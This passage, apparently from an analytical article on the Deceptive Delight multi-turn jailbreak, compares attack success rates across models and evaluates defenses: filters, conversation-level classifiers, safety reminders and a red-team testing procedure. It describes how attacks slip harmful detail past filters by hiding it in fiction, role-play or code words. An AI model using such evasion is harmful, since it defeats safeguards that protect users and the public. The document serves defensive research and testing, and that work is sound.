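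The Amazon results show that multi-turn attacks are not stronger on every model, at least as Cisco tests them. But Cisco compared two collections of attacks, and Conley and Chang chose the prompts partly for their high success rates. A model could do badly on the single-turn attacks because that collection contained tricks it was unusually vulnerable to.

The multi-turn results covered five types of attack, which did not include Deceptive Delight. Crescendo was the weakest, at 20.04%, and role-play was the strongest, at 29.89%. This fits the idea that fiction and personas can matter more than gradual escalation, although the role-play attacks also took several turns.

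The ten-point gap between attack types is small compared with the differences between models. For every attack type, the success rate against the most vulnerable model was at least 79 points higher than against the least vulnerable. Even a single model's settings can matter more than the choice of attack. Multi-turn attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88.30% of the time with its reasoning mode off and 43.47% with it on. In this mode, the model works through a problem before it answers. A difference between Deceptive Delight's success rate on one set of models and Crescendo's on another will therefore mostly reflect differences between the models.

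Academic work has not filled this gap. Li and colleagues, who finished their literature search in August 2026, classify 45 multi-turn jailbreak methods, including Crescendo and the Context Fusion Attack but not Deceptive Delight or Bad Likert Judge. Deceptive Delight seems to meet their criteria, which require at least two messages with replies, so they most likely missed it because they searched mainly in research databases and Unit 42 published on a company website. It would probably belong with the attacks that use earlier turns to change how the model interprets a later request, though it would be unusual in that group because it names the unsafe topic at the start.

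## How to defend a chatbot against it and test the defense

Unit 42 recommends content filters, a carefully written system prompt, and continuous testing. Chen and Lu didn't try any of these against Deceptive Delight. The evidence for them comes from tests on other attacks, and a developer can't assume that those results apply to this one.

### Filters on messages and replies

A filter on the user's messages could stop this attack at the first or third message, but the second looks harmless by itself. A filter on replies is probably better placed, since the harmful text appears in the second and third replies. But most of the surrounding text is an innocent story, which Unit 42 warns can lead a filter to overlook the unsafe part.

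The closest test is in Unit 42's article on Bad Likert Judge, an attack that exploits a model's ability to rate harmful text. Unit 42 repeated that attack with every available filter for messages and replies at its strongest setting, and reports that success rates fell by an average of "89.2 percentage points".

That can't be right, because no model's average success rate was above 87.6% to begin with. The figure can only be a relative reduction, meaning that the filters stopped about 89% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If filters cut Deceptive Delight's success rate by the same proportion, it would fall to

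$$64.6\% \times (1 - 0.892) \approx 7\%$$

This is only an illustration, and the real rate could easily be higher because Bad Likert Judge gives the model explicit guidelines for scoring harmful content, which a filter may recognize more easily than a request for a story. Unit 42 also doesn't say how many harmless requests the filters blocked at these settings, so readers can't weigh the benefit of strong filters against this drawback.

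Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* shows the drawback more clearly. It compares the filters on three unnamed cloud platforms in early 2025, using the same language model and the strictest filter settings on each. The researchers sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 single-message jailbreaks that had worked in earlier research. In a separate run without message filters, the model refused 109 of the jailbreaks, which left 14 harmful replies for the reply filters to catch.

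| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks blocked by the message filter (of 123) | 65 | 112 | 114 |
| Harmless prompts blocked by the message filter (of 1,000) | 1 | 6 | 131 |
| Harmful replies blocked by the reply filter (of 14) | 9 | 13 | 8 |

Platform 3's message filter caught only two more jailbreaks than Platform 2's, but blocked 125 more harmless prompts. On a public chatbot, where attacks are rare, the difference in harmless messages blocked would matter more than the difference in jailbreaks caught. If 10 of every 10,000 messages were attacks, either filter would stop about nine of them, but Platform 2's would also block about 60 harmless messages and Platform 3's about 1,300.

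These false alarm rates may not apply to fiction. The harmless prompts came mainly from collections of photography descriptions, encyclopedia questions, math problems and Python code. Of Platform 3's 131 mistakes, 95 were on math. A filter that rarely blocks such prompts might still block many crime stories.

Role-play prompts made up 59 of the 71 jailbreaks that Unit 42 lists as missed by the message filters. This doesn't show that filters are worse at stopping attacks that use fiction, because Unit 42 doesn't say how many of the 123 jailbreaks used role-play. If most of them did, most of the misses would be role-play even if the filters handled it no worse than anything else. The list is also slightly unreliable, since its 51 misses for Platform 1 and the 65 jailbreaks blocked there leave seven of the 123 unaccounted for.

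Filters can also perform better on familiar attacks than on new ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten openly available filter models on 1,445 single-message prompts. The most accurate, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 85.3% of them correctly. Its accuracy was 91.0% on prompts from public collections but 33.8% on 145 prompts that Young wrote for the study. The filter with the smallest drop classified only 49.7% of the new prompts correctly.

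One explanation is that the filters' training data included the public prompts. Another is that the new prompts were harder, because Young gave them plausible business or research settings. Young also acknowledges a possible bias toward styles likely to succeed. Either way, a filter's published score is weak evidence that it would stop a new attack. In March 2026, Unit 42 also reported that attackers can manipulate AI judges used as guardrails into allowing content they should block.

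### Filters that check the whole conversation

A filter should work better if it checks each message together with the earlier ones. Microsoft reported a similar result in 2024 while working on defenses against Crescendo. Giving its detectors more of the conversation significantly weakened the attack, even without improving the detectors themselves, though Microsoft gave no figures.

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reports results for a similar change. The researchers ran a detector on each user message alone, then on each message together with all the earlier ones, and counted a conversation as flagged if any turn triggered the detector. Including the earlier messages raised accuracy from 77.2% to 89.3%. The detector missed 4.2% of harmful conversations, down from 6.3%, and flagged 22.0% of harmless ones, down from 51.2%.

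So most of the benefit came from fewer false alarms. The detector still flagged more than a fifth of harmless conversations, which would be too many for most products. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 224 conversations.

False alarm rates for such detectors vary a lot. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), detectors set to catch 90% of the risky conversations in a separate benchmark flagged between 0% and 20% of about 1,000 ordinary chats. The rate depended on the detector's design and on which version of the benchmark the researchers used to set the threshold. A developer would therefore need to set the threshold using the product's own traffic.

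The most detailed report from a major developer is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). It describes how the company replaced two filters, one for the user's message and one for the reply alone, with a single classifier that evaluates the reply in the context of the whole conversation. Attackers had evaded the old filters by having the model use code words, which the reply filter classified as harmless because it never processed the request. The new classifier runs while the model is writing, so it can stop a reply partway through.

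Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The rate per attempt fell by about half, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, there would still be about a one in four chance of finding two or fewer of the 15 weaknesses in the new one.

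The new classifier also required about 50% more computation than the old pair. Anthropic then added a first stage that uses little computation, checks the model's internal activations, and passes only suspicious exchanges (about 5.5% of traffic) to a stronger classifier. This version flagged 0.05% of queries during a month of real traffic, and testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. It increases computation by roughly 1%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

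These results are impressive, but the company was testing its own system, and the classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They don't cover most of Unit 42's categories, such as hate and harassment. I expect violence to be harder to filter, because so much acceptable fiction contains it.

OpenAI also uses small classifiers to decide what to send to a slower filter that reasons from a written policy, as described in OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*. OpenAI sometimes runs the slower filter in the background so that users don't have to wait, though presumably some harmful text could then reach them before the filter intervenes.

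Developers who can train their own model can teach it to review the conversation before each reply and weigh a harmless reading of the user's intent against a hostile one. The model then answers, answers cautiously or refuses. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to do this in *TRACE*. Seven multi-turn attacks had an average success rate of 14.5% against it, compared with 74.9% against the undefended model and 31.4% against the best rival defense.

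The model complied with 93.3% of harmless requests that sounded sensitive and refused the rest. Five of the seven attacks had also supplied training examples, and Deceptive Delight was not among the seven. However, one of the warning signs in the training, a request wrapped in fiction or role-play, is directly relevant to Deceptive Delight.

### A narrower system prompt

Unit 42 suggests using the system prompt to set boundaries on topics, repeat safety reminders and give the model a specific role. It offers no test results for any of these.

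The most useful defense against Deceptive Delight is probably a narrow role with firm boundaries. A shopping assistant has no reason to write stories, so it could decline the first message without judging whether the topic is unsafe. It would also decline harmless stories. That hardly matters in a shop, but it would make a general assistant or a writing tool much less useful. Even some narrow roles leave a chatbot open to the attack. One of Unit 42's examples is a school educator, and teachers often ask for stories.

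Unit 42 recommends adding safety reminders before and after the user's message. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It tested two fixed reminders on jailbreak prompts that had worked before. The prompts succeeded 96.0% of the time without a reminder, 41.0% with the first reminder, and 30.5% with the second. Refusals of ordinary harmless requests rose from 0% to 0.13% with the first reminder and to 2.9% with the second, more effective one.

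A reminder takes little effort to add and seems worth having, but three in ten of these attacks still succeeded against even the better one. The wording probably matters for Deceptive Delight too. A reminder to look for harm in the user's latest message would help little in the second turn, when that message is innocent. Reminding the model to check what it is about to write would make more sense.

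### How to test the defense

Defenders should test the complete system, including its filters and system prompt, and should first get permission from whoever runs each part. Young left commercial filters out of the study because their terms of service restrict adversarial testing. Microsoft's open framework PyRIT can automate much of the testing.

1. Measure the baseline by sending each unsafe topic directly, with filters off and then on. A high success rate with filters off exposes weak basic safeguards or topics that aren't really harmful.

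2. Run the multi-turn attack with filters off and then on. The first run exposes weak built-in safeguards that filters would hide, and the second exposes attacks that get past the filters. Single-message tests are no substitute. Conley and Chang point to a model with a headline success rate of 2.19% that still failed 11.16% of multi-turn attacks. The conversations should also be live, because a saved transcript contains replies that the current model might never have written. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, draw the same distinction between fixed transcripts and conversations in which each reply affects what comes next.

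3. Score every reply in the conversation, and record what stopped each failed attempt. A test that scores only the last reply would count an attempt as blocked if the filter stopped the third reply, even if the second had already given the user harmful detail.

4. Have people check a sample of the LLM judge's verdicts, including attempts that it scored as failures. This exposes a judge that misses harmful passages in a long story or overreacts to alarming words. Unit 42 did check its judge for Bad Likert Judge, and found 85% accuracy against scores that people had assigned. With filters on, there may be few enough apparent successes for people to read them all. At a 7% success rate, 1,000 attempts would produce about 70.

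5. Count refusals of harmless stories. The test should include grim but acceptable themes, several topics per story and follow-up requests for detail, so that the conversations resemble the attack in everything except the unsafe content. This exposes a defense that works by refusing fiction. In the test of detectors with and without conversation history, one detector caught every harmful conversation, but only because it flagged every conversation.

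6. Repeat the test after each change to the model, its settings, the filters or the system prompt. Otherwise an update can quietly undo a defense that used to work. In Cisco's tests, switching off Grok's reasoning mode roughly doubled the success rate of multi-turn attacks. Some of the topics should be new each time, since Young's results suggest that filters may do much better on prompts they have met before.

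A defense can block every attack in a small test and still fail on some untested topics. Suppose the attack works on a share $q$ of all unsafe topics, and a defender tests 40 topics chosen at random. The chance that the attack fails on all 40 is $(1-q)^{40}$, which is still 5% when $q$ is about 7%. A defender who saw no successes in 40 topics therefore could not confidently rule out that the attack works on one topic in 14. Ruling out a share above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 topics without a success.
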